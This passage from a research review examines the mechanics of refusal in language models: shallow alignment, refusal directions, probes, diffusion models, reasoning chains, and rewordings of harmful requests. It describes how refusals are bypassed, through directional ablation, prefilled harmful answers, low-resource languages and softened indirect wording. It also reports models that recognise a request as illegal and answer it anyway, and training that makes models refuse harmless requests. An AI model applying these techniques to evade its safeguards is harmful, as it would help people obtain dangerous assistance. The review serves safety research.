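Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the model almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer that it could lose reward for it.

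*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. The training loss at one position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its derivative with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the derivative is −0.98, so training pushes the logit up strongly. If the later words already have a probability of 0.95 because they follow naturally from the opening, the derivative is −0.05, so training changes their logits little.

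Their proof assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token a probability close to 1. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5, where the derivative is still half its maximum. The mechanism is probably real, but the decline should be gentler than the theorem predicts, and the missing examples that Qi and colleagues describe may matter as much.

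*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety training to the sequential loss itself, arguing that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged curriculum made safety training deeper than standard direct preference optimisation did, which wouldn't happen if the loss were the main cause. Between positions 20 and 100, training's average suppression of unsafe-answer tokens across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the curriculum.

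Models that reason about safety before answering depart further from the 2024 pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that divergence from the base model is high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general requests. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment, then a token that marks its decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. The old pattern has moved more than it has ended, since the two versions still converge after the decision.

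"A few tokens deep" is therefore a fair description of Llama 2, the first Gemma models, and much training since, but it is not a fixed property of language models.

### What the model registers once an answer is under way

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how far into a harmful answer the newer training can still produce a refusal. They gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four datasets. The standard chat model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases. A version trained on Qi and colleagues' broken-off answers refused in 47 to 61%, but its refusal rate kept falling as the answers got longer.

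They also tested whether the model's activations distinguish harmful answers from benign ones. They interrupted both kinds of answer every 25 tokens, inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and trained a linear probe on the activations at those tokens. For comparison, they trained another probe on the last token the model had written. Across several model families, the probes on the inserted tokens were more than 99.5% accurate, clearly better than the probes on the last written token. In Llama-3.1-8B, as the answer grew, harmful and benign answers became easier to separate at the inserted tokens but harder to separate at the last written token.

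A longer harmful answer contains more harmful words, so some of that growth would occur even if the model understood nothing new. But the extra words should have helped both probes, and only one improved. The better explanation is that attention gathers the evidence at template tokens, where training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse, and gathers much less of it in the middle of a sentence.

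The model's behaviour fits this. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the template tokens and let the model continue writing, well-trained models refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful answer. The request and the harmful text had not changed, but the inserted tokens had in effect given the models another first token.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a model's refusals can collapse even when its harm reading at the end of the prompt has not changed.

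### Models that start to answer and then refuse

Some models start to comply with a request and then refuse it without any outside intervention. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced one such reversal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The request hid its dangerous word in a puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence that began to comply, and then wrote "However" and refused.

The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each of a model's learned features raised or lowered the probability of a particular output token. Features for harmful requests became strongly active only after the model had restated the request in its own words. Even then the model continued, with about a 5% probability of switching to "I" and refusing. After the next word, about 30% of sampled continuations backed out in some way. One word later, the model was very likely to continue until it reached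 a comma or a full stop.

In the graph for "However", the harmful-request features acted together with features that respond to the start of a new sentence. The model seems to have been ready to refuse earlier, with grammar delaying the refusal until the sentence ended. Text rarely breaks off after a verb, but a new sentence can begin with almost anything.

The interventions complicate this account. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, the model refused directly, without the "However". When they let the attention patterns change as well, the model went on complying. So the new-sentence features matter, but mainly through attention, which the graphs do not explain. The researchers could also make the model refuse at once by artificially activating a feature for making the weapon just after the model wrote the dangerous word.

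A single traced answer cannot show how common such reversals are. But *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same timing in models other than Claude, which tend to finish a harmful sentence before they begin to refuse.

This should change how we read the KL curves, because Qi and colleagues averaged the divergence over many answers at each token position. If safety training also raised the probability of "However" at the start of each new sentence, the effect would fall at token 19 in one answer and token 34 in another, and averaging would spread it into a low, flat line. Averaging by distance from the last full stop would be a better test for reversals.

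### Sarvam-30B: a refusal assembled during generation

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* makes the most detailed argument that refusal depends on generation. It studies Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, in which the MLP is divided into 128 networks, called experts, and each token passes through six. Like other multilingual models, Sarvam-30B often answers harmful requests in a less common language when it would refuse the same requests in English.

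The researchers tested whether the model fails to detect the harm in those languages. They translated 100 pairs of malicious and matched benign prompts to get versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and calculated a harmfulness direction for each language. At layer 11, the directions for the five Indian languages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The model also represents language least in this region of the network. A probe that identified which of the six languages a prompt was in was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing.

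The middle layers therefore detect harm in all six languages and represent it in nearly the same form. The signal is stronger in English, where the direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points more accurate. The researchers conclude that the safety gap "is not a failure to detect harm". Detection does not fail outright in any of the six languages, but the weaker signal outside English could still account for part of the gap.

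Next they took the difference in activations between refused and answered requests at the point where the model gives its verdict. At every layer, the cosine between this refusal direction and the harmfulness direction was at most 0.10. For individual languages at layer 11, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.15. The length of the refusal difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, so the change that accompanies refusal occurs mostly in later layers, although activations generally grow with depth too. As with the two directions in Llama 2, part of the separation may come from measuring them at different tokens, in this case harmfulness at the prompt and refusal at the verdict.

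#### One injection and many

The researchers added the harmfulness direction at layer 10, in the middle of the network, and used a logit lens to follow the log-probability of a refusal token through the later layers. If refusal were a direct readout of harm, this addition should make a refusal more likely at the end of the same forward pass.

| Layer | Without the added vector | With it | Change |
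|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

They describe the effect as fading within about two layers. By their figures, it is almost intact at layer 12, has lost nearly two thirds of its size by layer 14, and is gone at the output. Adding the vector at several layers prolonged the effect by only one or two layers, and no injection in a single pass raised the refusal token in layers 15 to 18.

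They then added the same vector at layer 10 at every generation step. This made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in the Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% interval 50 to 78%), but only 4% of benign requests. A random vector of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases, so most of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

A sweep over layers, with the vector again added at every step, gave these refusal rates:

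| Layer where the vector was added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The rate for layer 10 is 80% here and 65% in the main experiment, at the same nominal strength, which gives some idea of how noisy these figures are. The decline after layer 10 is too large to be noise. The researchers take it as a sign that the model commits to its decision about harm around layers 11 to 12. But they used one strength throughout. At layer 10 the added vector was about 27% as long as the activation, and if activations are longer at layer 14, the same vector is a smaller push there. Repeating the sweep at a fixed percentage of the activation's length would separate the effect of depth from the effect of relative strength.

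The researchers conclude from the contrast between one injection and many that Sarvam-30B builds up a refusal as it writes, rather than settling it in a single pass. The conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the number of injections. The single-pass test measured the probability of a refusal token, while the repeated test measured whether the finished answer was a refusal. A log-probability of −38 means the model was extremely unlikely to refuse with its next token, which is expected of a model that writes out its reasoning first. A single injection might have changed that reasoning, and therefore the final decision, without raising the probability of a refusal token. The missing experiment is to inject once, let the model finish its answer, and count refusals.

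#### The late layers

Gradient-based estimates attributed the final shift towards refusal to the experts in layer 18 (+9.5), with attention in the same layer opposing it (−8.9). Halving that layer's attention output turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals. It caused one refusal in 35 benign requests and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by only 9%. Doubling the experts' output instead more than doubled perplexity and garbled the text. Editing only the attention heads identified by the estimates had no effect, consistent with the patching experiments in which single heads rarely mattered.

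The late layers may also explain the difference between languages. For each layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm. The overlap between the English list and the others fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18, where 1 would mean identical lists. A harm signal that all the languages share ends up in almost entirely different experts, so a weakness in one language need not affect another.

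In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers again found late experts that promote refusal and late attention that opposes it. They ran that model without a chain of thought, so they could not use it to test the claim about generation. The evidence for that claim comes only from Sarvam-30B, and a model that answers immediately may well work differently.

### Early position or early time: diffusion language models

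A model that writes from left to right generates the first token of its answer first. If safety training acts on the opening of the answer, it could be acting on the tokens' position in the text or on when the model generates them, and no experiment on such a model can fully separate the two.

Diffusion language models can separate them. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer of only blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other blanks for later steps, so it can fill in the fortieth word before the first. It also has no causal masking, so every position can use information from every other.

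Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, could extract an effective refusal direction in three diffusion models from template tokens that come before the user's request. In an ordinary chat model, those tokens carry no information about the request. The best direction still came from a token after the request in all three models. Ablating the direction had the most effect during the early steps and in the middle to late layers.

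That suggests the early steps of generation matter. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, reached a similar result by adapting Qi and colleagues' divergence measure to two chat versions of LLaDA, an open diffusion model. For 150 prompts, they showed the models a harmful answer one token at a time, in three orders: left to right, most confident token first, and random. In every order, the chat and base models' predictions diverged most in the earliest steps. Position can't explain this pattern, because the early tokens in the random order come from all over the answer. But the predictions may converge later only because each revealed token makes the rest of the harmful answer easier for both models to predict.

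Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, varied position directly. Before the first step, they fixed a short refusal sentence at one of five places in a 128-token answer, and let base models fill in the rest. These are the percentages of answers to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe:

| Place of the refusal sentence | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
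| No sentence | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| Start | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 12.5% of the way in | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| 25% | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| 75% | 41.9 | 60.4 |

The sentence appeared equally early in time in every row, so the large differences between rows are effects of position. In Dream, a refusal placed three quarters of the way through the answer had very little effect. A compliant sentence pushed the chat models in the opposite direction, again most strongly at the start. Wang and colleagues also read the table as evidence that early timing matters, because LLaDA became safer wherever the sentence was placed. But a classifier may be more likely to rate any answer as safe if it contains an apology, and the table has no row in which the same sentence appears late in time.

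Their second experiment varied when they intervened. At a chosen step, if the model's top prediction for any blank was "sorry" or "can't", they fixed that word immediately. In base models, this reduced unsafe answers when done in the first few steps and had almost no effect after about the eighth. But they intervened only when the model was already predicting a refusal word. If such predictions become rarer as the answer fills up, late interventions will seem weak partly because there are fewer of them. Fixing the same sentence in the same place at different steps would show whether timing itself matters.

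In the same study, a refusal word was the top prediction at some step, somewhere in the first 16 positions, in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but it ended up in the text in only 4% and 2% of them. In safe answers, the refusal signal lasted about 20 steps before the model fixed a token, compared with 5 to 7 in unsafe ones. The 98% is probably too high, because the list of refusal words, which the researchers compiled automatically, includes "really" and "information" for Dream. The difference in duration is more convincing, and suggests that these models often lean towards refusing for a while and then stop before any word of the refusal has appeared.

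In another study of diffusion models, *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found instead that tokens in the middle of the answer matter more for safety than those at the beginning. They also found that diffusion models by default tend to fill in an answer roughly from beginning to end. In ordinary use, the tokens that come first in the answer are therefore still mostly the ones generated first, and an experimenter has to intervene to separate position from time.

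The findings agree more on timing. *DiffuGuard* also reports that the tokens a model fixes in the early steps decisively influence whether the final answer is safe. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, compared diffusion with left-to-right sampling and concluded that the sampling method affects refusal separately from what the model has learned to represent. If so, two systems could represent a request as equally harmful and still differ in whether they refuse it, because one of them has to choose its first word before the rest of the answer.

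## Resampling experiments: when reasoning models decide

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the chain isn't part of the reply. The model can consider how people forge signatures, observe that forgery is a crime, and then still either comply or refuse. So the argument that a chat model must decide before its first answer token doesn't carry over to reasoning models. The decision could fall at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the chain, or at the switch from chain to answer. In a model with 32 layers, a chain of 500 tokens adds 16,000 combinations of layer and token where the decision could occur to the 384 in the signature prompt.

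The chain of thought also increases the influence of chance, because each randomly drawn token feeds into the passes after it, so the same prompt can lead to chains that diverge. Resampling measures this by fixing the text up to some point, generating the rest repeatedly, and checking how much the outcomes still differ. It doesn't alter the model's activations, unlike the experiments that provided evidence that Sarvam-30B builds up its refusals during generation.

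### Five chains per prompt, five answers per chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues (ICML 2026) resampled four open models. Two of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, learned to reason by distillation, which is training on a larger model's output, here about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger Qwen3 model in a similar way. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and is the only one of the four with documented training in reasoning about safety policies.

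The experiments used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. The variance comparison used 500 more borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original ones. Each model wrote five reasoning chains per prompt and five answers per chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge model, given only the prompt and the answer, scored each answer for compliance. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they were.

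Let $s_{ij}$ be the scores of the answers that followed chain $j$ for prompt $i$, and $s_i$ all the scores for that prompt. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $k$ for the number of chains, the study works out two figures for each prompt,

$$\sigma[s_i] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma[s_{i1}]+\dots+\sigma[s_{ik}]}{k},$$

and averages each of them over all the prompts.

If the model has decided before the chain begins, it shouldn't matter which chain it writes, and the two averages should be about equal. In the paper's example, the chain determines the score. A prompt has two chains, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 when the answers are pooled, because every score is then 0.5 away from the mean of 0.5.

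| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The average standard deviation within a chain is lower than the pooled standard deviation in every model, but part of that drop would appear even if the chains had no influence. Suppose a model gives five answers from each of five chains, refusing 24 times and complying once by chance. The pooled standard deviation is 0.20. The chain with the odd answer has a standard deviation of 0.40 and the other four have 0, so the average is 0.08, a drop of 60%. Prompts like this could account for some of the 38 to 49% drops in the three distilled models, but they can't account for the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

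Individual prompts are better evidence. On some, a model refused in every answer after certain chains and complied in every answer after others. If the chain had no effect and each answer were a coin flip, all five answers after a given chain would agree with a probability of 1 in 16, and this would happen for all five chains about once in a million prompts. The researchers found at least 32 prompts with nearly this much agreement in each of the two models they studied further, so the chain clearly causes the outcome on those prompts.

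When the outcome hardly varies, as with most prompts for GPT-OSS-20B, the comparison can't show when the model decided. It may have decided before the chain of thought began, or it may reach the same decision during every chain, as Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where in the chain the outcome settles

The verdict often appears near the end of a complete chain, so fixing the whole chain can't show which part mattered. The researchers therefore tested partial chains in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each model, they randomly drew 32 prompts from those with a pooled standard deviation of at least 0.43 and an average within-chain standard deviation of at most 0.03. They kept none of the chain, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. The model wrote the rest of the chain and an answer ten times from each point.

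In the Llama model, the spread of outcomes collapsed early, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it shrank gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function.

That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, and the printed examples suggest that they were tested on different kinds of prompts. The Llama model's examples include plainly harmful requests, such as one about identity theft. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a social media post against surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally distress people at risk of self-harm. Any model might take longer to decide on requests like these. The experiment shows that a first sentence can determine the outcome, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the selection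 left out every prompt whose outcome was stable.

To test opening sentences separately, the researchers started new chains with sentences the Llama model had written and had the model continue each one 15 times. Five openings that all restated the identity theft request led to average compliance scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98. Across the six requests in the paper, 16 of 28 openings led to an average either below 0.1 or at least 0.9. Openings that mentioned someone asking for the harmful thing almost always led to refusal.

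The openings for a given request describe much the same aim, so a failure to recognise harm probably does not explain such large differences. The effect resembles that of rewording a request, except that the model generated the words itself, partly by chance. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The two models may have inherited these associations from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers did not test that model or try openings from the Qwen model on the Llama model.

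Directional ablation also worked less reliably in these models than in chat models without a chain of thought. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, the average compliance score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and on whether the direction came from the post-instruction tokens or the chain. Ablation typically lowered the models' scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. With one of the two directions ablated, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its chains. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in one distilled model, the activations and the written chain each carry part of the refusal, which helps explain why a single direction captures less of it.

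### Predicting the outcome before the chain begins

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that most of these decisions come early. They trained linear probes on the final-layer activation at the first token of the chain of thought in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted whether the eventual answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Probes given only the first word scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the pooled prompts, so the activation carried information that the word did not. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

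The researchers also analysed harmful and harmless prompts separately, so the probes could not succeed just by detecting harm. The probes may still have picked up on which benchmark a prompt came from. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one benchmark and 3% of those from another, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the benchmark.

Ri and colleagues then cut each chain at 20%, 40% and so on of its length, and made the model answer immediately, eight times from each cut. With $q$ for the share of the eight answers that were refusals, they averaged

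$$4q(1-q).$$

This measure is 0 if all eight answers agree, 0.44 if one differs, and would average 0.875 if the answers were coin flips. It was already below 0.2 in every model when only the first 20% of the chain remained.

They conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome, but this measure can't show that because the forced answers skip the later thinking. Suppose all eight answers comply after 20% of the chain and all eight refuse after the whole chain. The measure is 0 both times, even though the decision has reversed. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model finish the chain before it answers.

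A sentence-level analysis in the same study supports the conclusion better. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of a chain as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34% of chains changed sides at least once, depending on the model. For each change, the researchers compared 100 forced answers from before the change with 100 from after it. In 71 to 92% of cases the difference was not statistically significant, and about three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the forced answers already agreed. A chain can therefore keep changing sides after its outcome is practically fixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found few recoveries. Models rarely wrote harmful reasoning, but when they did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

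The chain of thought still has some influence. Ri and colleagues found that switching thinking on changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30% of prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused more with it on, both for requests it should refuse and for those it shouldn't, while the other three models tended to comply more.

These results are compatible with much of what Yamaguchi and colleagues found. A probe can predict most outcomes on a broad set of prompts and still fail on the minority whose outcome can depend on a randomly drawn sentence, which are the prompts Yamaguchi and colleagues selected. The two studies are harder to reconcile on GPT-OSS-20B, where one found that the decision settled gradually and the other found little variation after the first fifth of the chain. Either the different prompts or the forced answers could explain this. Sentence-by-sentence resampling on an unselected set of prompts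 would help separate the two explanations.

### Following the signal along the chain

Other probe studies place the important change at different points. Chan, Yong and Bach (*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, 2025) trained probes on the activation at the end of each sentence in the chain to predict whether a model's final answer to a harmful request would be safe. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose steadily from about 50 with none of the chain to between 75 and 80 with all of it. This suggests the chain adds information about the outcome, although the result is only a correlation.

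A probe trained on the model's activations predicted the outcome better than GPT-4.1 or human readers did from the text of the chain of thought, even though the probe had only 100 training examples. The model sometimes wrote in its chain that the request was illegal and then answered it anyway.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, applied a refusal probe at every token of the prompt and chain of thought. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score climbed, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template tokens that close the chain. Better-aligned models showed little or no such fall. They infer that the weaker models are set to refuse for most of the chain and that something suppresses the refusal at the end.

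The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so its high scores in the middle of the chain may reflect harm rather than a coming refusal. They therefore don't establish that the model intends to refuse. The interventions are stronger evidence that a change late in the chain affects whether it does. A small set of attention heads lowered the score at the closing tokens, and silencing them reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the chain short also led to more refusals, so extra thinking can make these models less likely to refuse.

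*First Token Matters* reports a sharp drop at the opposite end of the chain. It compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal vectors taken from the chat models. Both kinds of model have similar values along these vectors while they process a harmful prompt, but the reasoning model's value falls at the first generated token. Yin and colleagues also studied all three of the paper's distilled models.

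Some of that fall is expected, because at this token the chat model is starting a refusal while the reasoning model is starting a chain of thought. The chain usually opens with an agreeable word, often even when the model will later refuse. A vector that partly tracks the opening words of a refusal would therefore drop there regardless of what the model had decided. If the probe Yin and colleagues used mainly detects harm, this drop doesn't contradict the one they found, because the two measurements would track different signals.

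The paper's intervention, which forced the chain to begin with one safety-related word, is more informative than its comparison. It reduced harmful answers from 37% to 4% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49% to 20% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better. The first few words of the chain can therefore change the outcome in these distilled models, which agrees with the effect of opening sentences in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment.

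*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small medical study, more directly separates recognizing an unsafe request from refusing it. It uses a readout that puts a model's internal state into words at each token. While the model was processing the request, safety concerns appeared in the readout for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it went on to refuse, all six unsafe requests it answered, and none of the 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal were concentrated at the start of the answer and never appeared in the six cases where the model answered an unsafe request. With so few requests the percentages mean little, but concern during the prompt evidently did not guarantee a refusal.

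### Training models to reason about safety policy

Developers can try to give the chain of thought more influence by training models to consult safety rules in it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the method, in which a strong reasoning model receives a request with the policies for its category and writes a chain of thought and an answer. Developers then train a weaker model on these examples to identify and apply the relevant policies without needing their full text in every prompt.

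Ri and colleagues tested STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of policy-based reasoning, along with other training methods. Training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 reduced its compliance with harmful prompts from 87% to 41%, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6% to 46%. GPT-OSS-20B changed in the opposite direction, with compliance with harmful prompts rising from 27% to 72% and refusal of harmless ones falling from 45% to 15%. That model had already learned to reason about policies, and the new examples may have disrupted what it had learned.

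STAR-1 and a related method also made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11. Part of the decision may have moved into the chain of thought. But if the models were deliberating more, we would expect the chains to contain more switches between refusing and complying that affected the answer, and they did not.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that external policies make models too cautious, and that assessing whether the user's intent is harmful is enough. In its example, a model trained with STAR-1 refuses a harmless request because it contains the word "weed", while a model trained to assess intent answers it. One example is weak evidence, and Ri and colleagues' results count against the general claim. When they tested another method that adds an assessment of harm to the chain of thought without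 a policy, over-refusal rose in all four models.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training the model to decide before it reasons. A classifier trained on a safe model's decisions assigns each request a probability of refusal, which is used to train the reasoning model's internal representations. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without writing a chain of thought, and to reason only about harmless ones. A model that learned this fully would refuse from its first token, as an ordinary chat model does.

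## Controlled rewording: the same aim in different words

When a reasoning model restates a harmful request in its chain of thought, its wording can determine whether it refuses. By rewording the user's request instead, researchers can choose what changes, check that the aim stays the same, and measure the effect on the model's internal signals.

A model might answer a reworded harmful request for any of three reasons. It may not detect the harm, in which case its harm reading should fall while it processes the prompt. It may detect the harm without acting on it, so that the harm reading stays high but the refusal signal weakens. Or it may detect the harm late, so that the reading is low for the prompt and rises during the answer. All three explanations assume that the rewording preserved the request. If the rewording made the request harmless, answering it was correct.

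### What makes two requests the same

Two requests have the same aim if a full answer to either one would also satisfy the other. Similar wording is a poor test, since requests about forging a signature and forging a horseshoe differ by one word but ask for different things.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used this test to study explicitness, or how plainly a request states its aim. Each of 647 harmful requests came in three versions with the same aim. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening. Karne used the original request as whichever version it matched, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so nearly all the indirect versions are machine-written.

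Two other language models then checked each set, and both had to confirm that the new versions asked for the same thing in the same detail. The two models also rated each version's explicitness on a ten-point scale, and their average rating had to rise by at least two points from one level to the next. More than a third of the sets needed several attempts. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to reword and 24 whose direct and blunt versions were only paraphrases of each other.

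Two people also examined 100 of the sets without knowing which version was which. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in every set. They identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The comparison between indirect and direct wording is therefore better supported than the one between direct and blunt.

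### One set of requests at three levels of explicitness

Karne sent every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times, with its reasoning mode off, and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B. These are the numbers of requests, out of 647, that each model answered:

| Model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 340 (53%) | 71 (11%) | 12 (2%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 482 (74%) | 114 (18%) | 27 (4%) |

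The pattern in Gemma held within each of the three benchmarks that supplied the requests. The indirect versions were the longest, but the direct ones were shorter than the blunt ones, so length can't explain a steady fall from indirect to blunt.

A request counts as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. This is a reasonable measure of risk, because a user can ask again, but it overstates how often the model complies. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight responses complies is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. The model therefore no longer reliably refused the 340 indirect requests, but it may still have refused many of them most of the time.

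### Is a softer request a milder one?

Gemma always refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version of each. To test whether the softer versions had asked for something milder, Karne had two automated graders judge each answer against the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Two people who rated a sample of about 200 answers found nearly all of them harmful. In most cases, then, Gemma supplied what the original request had asked for.

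Another form of the objection is that a blunt version can spell out the user's bad intentions, while a softer one leaves the reader to infer them. The two versions then ask for the same help but give different evidence about the person asking. A locksmith has more reason to refuse someone who describes a planned burglary than someone who asks a vague question about locks. Grading the answers can't settle this, because it measures what information the model gave away, not what the request revealed about the user.

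The direct versions were written to name the act in neutral terms, without stating malice or illegality, yet Gemma answered only 71 of them, compared with 340 of the indirect ones. Most of the change therefore occurred between two versions that don't state a bad intention. The objection still partly holds because some indirect versions suggest an innocent purpose, which gives the model a reason to answer that the direct versions don't.

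### How far the harm reading fell

Karne also took harm readings in Gemma. The harmfulness direction came from the last instruction token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a refusal direction came from the last template token of a separate set. Karne expressed both readings in standard deviations calculated from 10,000 ordinary user messages.

| Version | Gemma's response | Requests | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
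|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | answered | 340 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Indirect | refused | 307 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Direct | answered | 71 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct | refused | 576 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Blunt | answered | 12 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Blunt | refused | 635 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The harm reading fell most where the model's behaviour changed. Across the 344 requests whose outcome changed, it fell by 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and a softer one that the model answered. Of these requests, 284 were refused in both the blunt and the direct version, and their reading fell by 2.4 between the direct and the indirect version. Softening a request lowers its reading whether or not the outcome changes, but the averages in the table imply that the reading for the other 363 requests fell by only about 0.9 between the direct and the indirect version.

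The refusal reading also fell, by 5.0 and 5.7, as we would expect if the model refused less because it recognised less harm. But recognition seems to have weakened rather than disappeared, since half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered still had a higher harm reading than 90% of ordinary messages.

The evidence is also only correlational, because Karne did not raise Gemma's harm reading on indirect requests to see whether the refusals came back. The reading may partly measure wording, as did the probes that Wang and colleagues trained, which flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. The versions of a request may also end in different tokens, which can shift the reading.

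One of Karne's own experiments, on a separate model called Qwen3Guard that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, makes this worry more serious. Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 450 harmless requests and calculated the average shift in activations from indirect to blunt. Adding half of that shift to the activations for indirect harmful requests raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations and the share it classified as unsafe from 26% to 70%. Random shifts of the same size left the share at 26 to 28%. The added shift came from harmless text, so bluntness alone can make a request look harmful to this guard. Gemma may behave differently, but part of the fall in its harm reading could also come from a change in bluntness.

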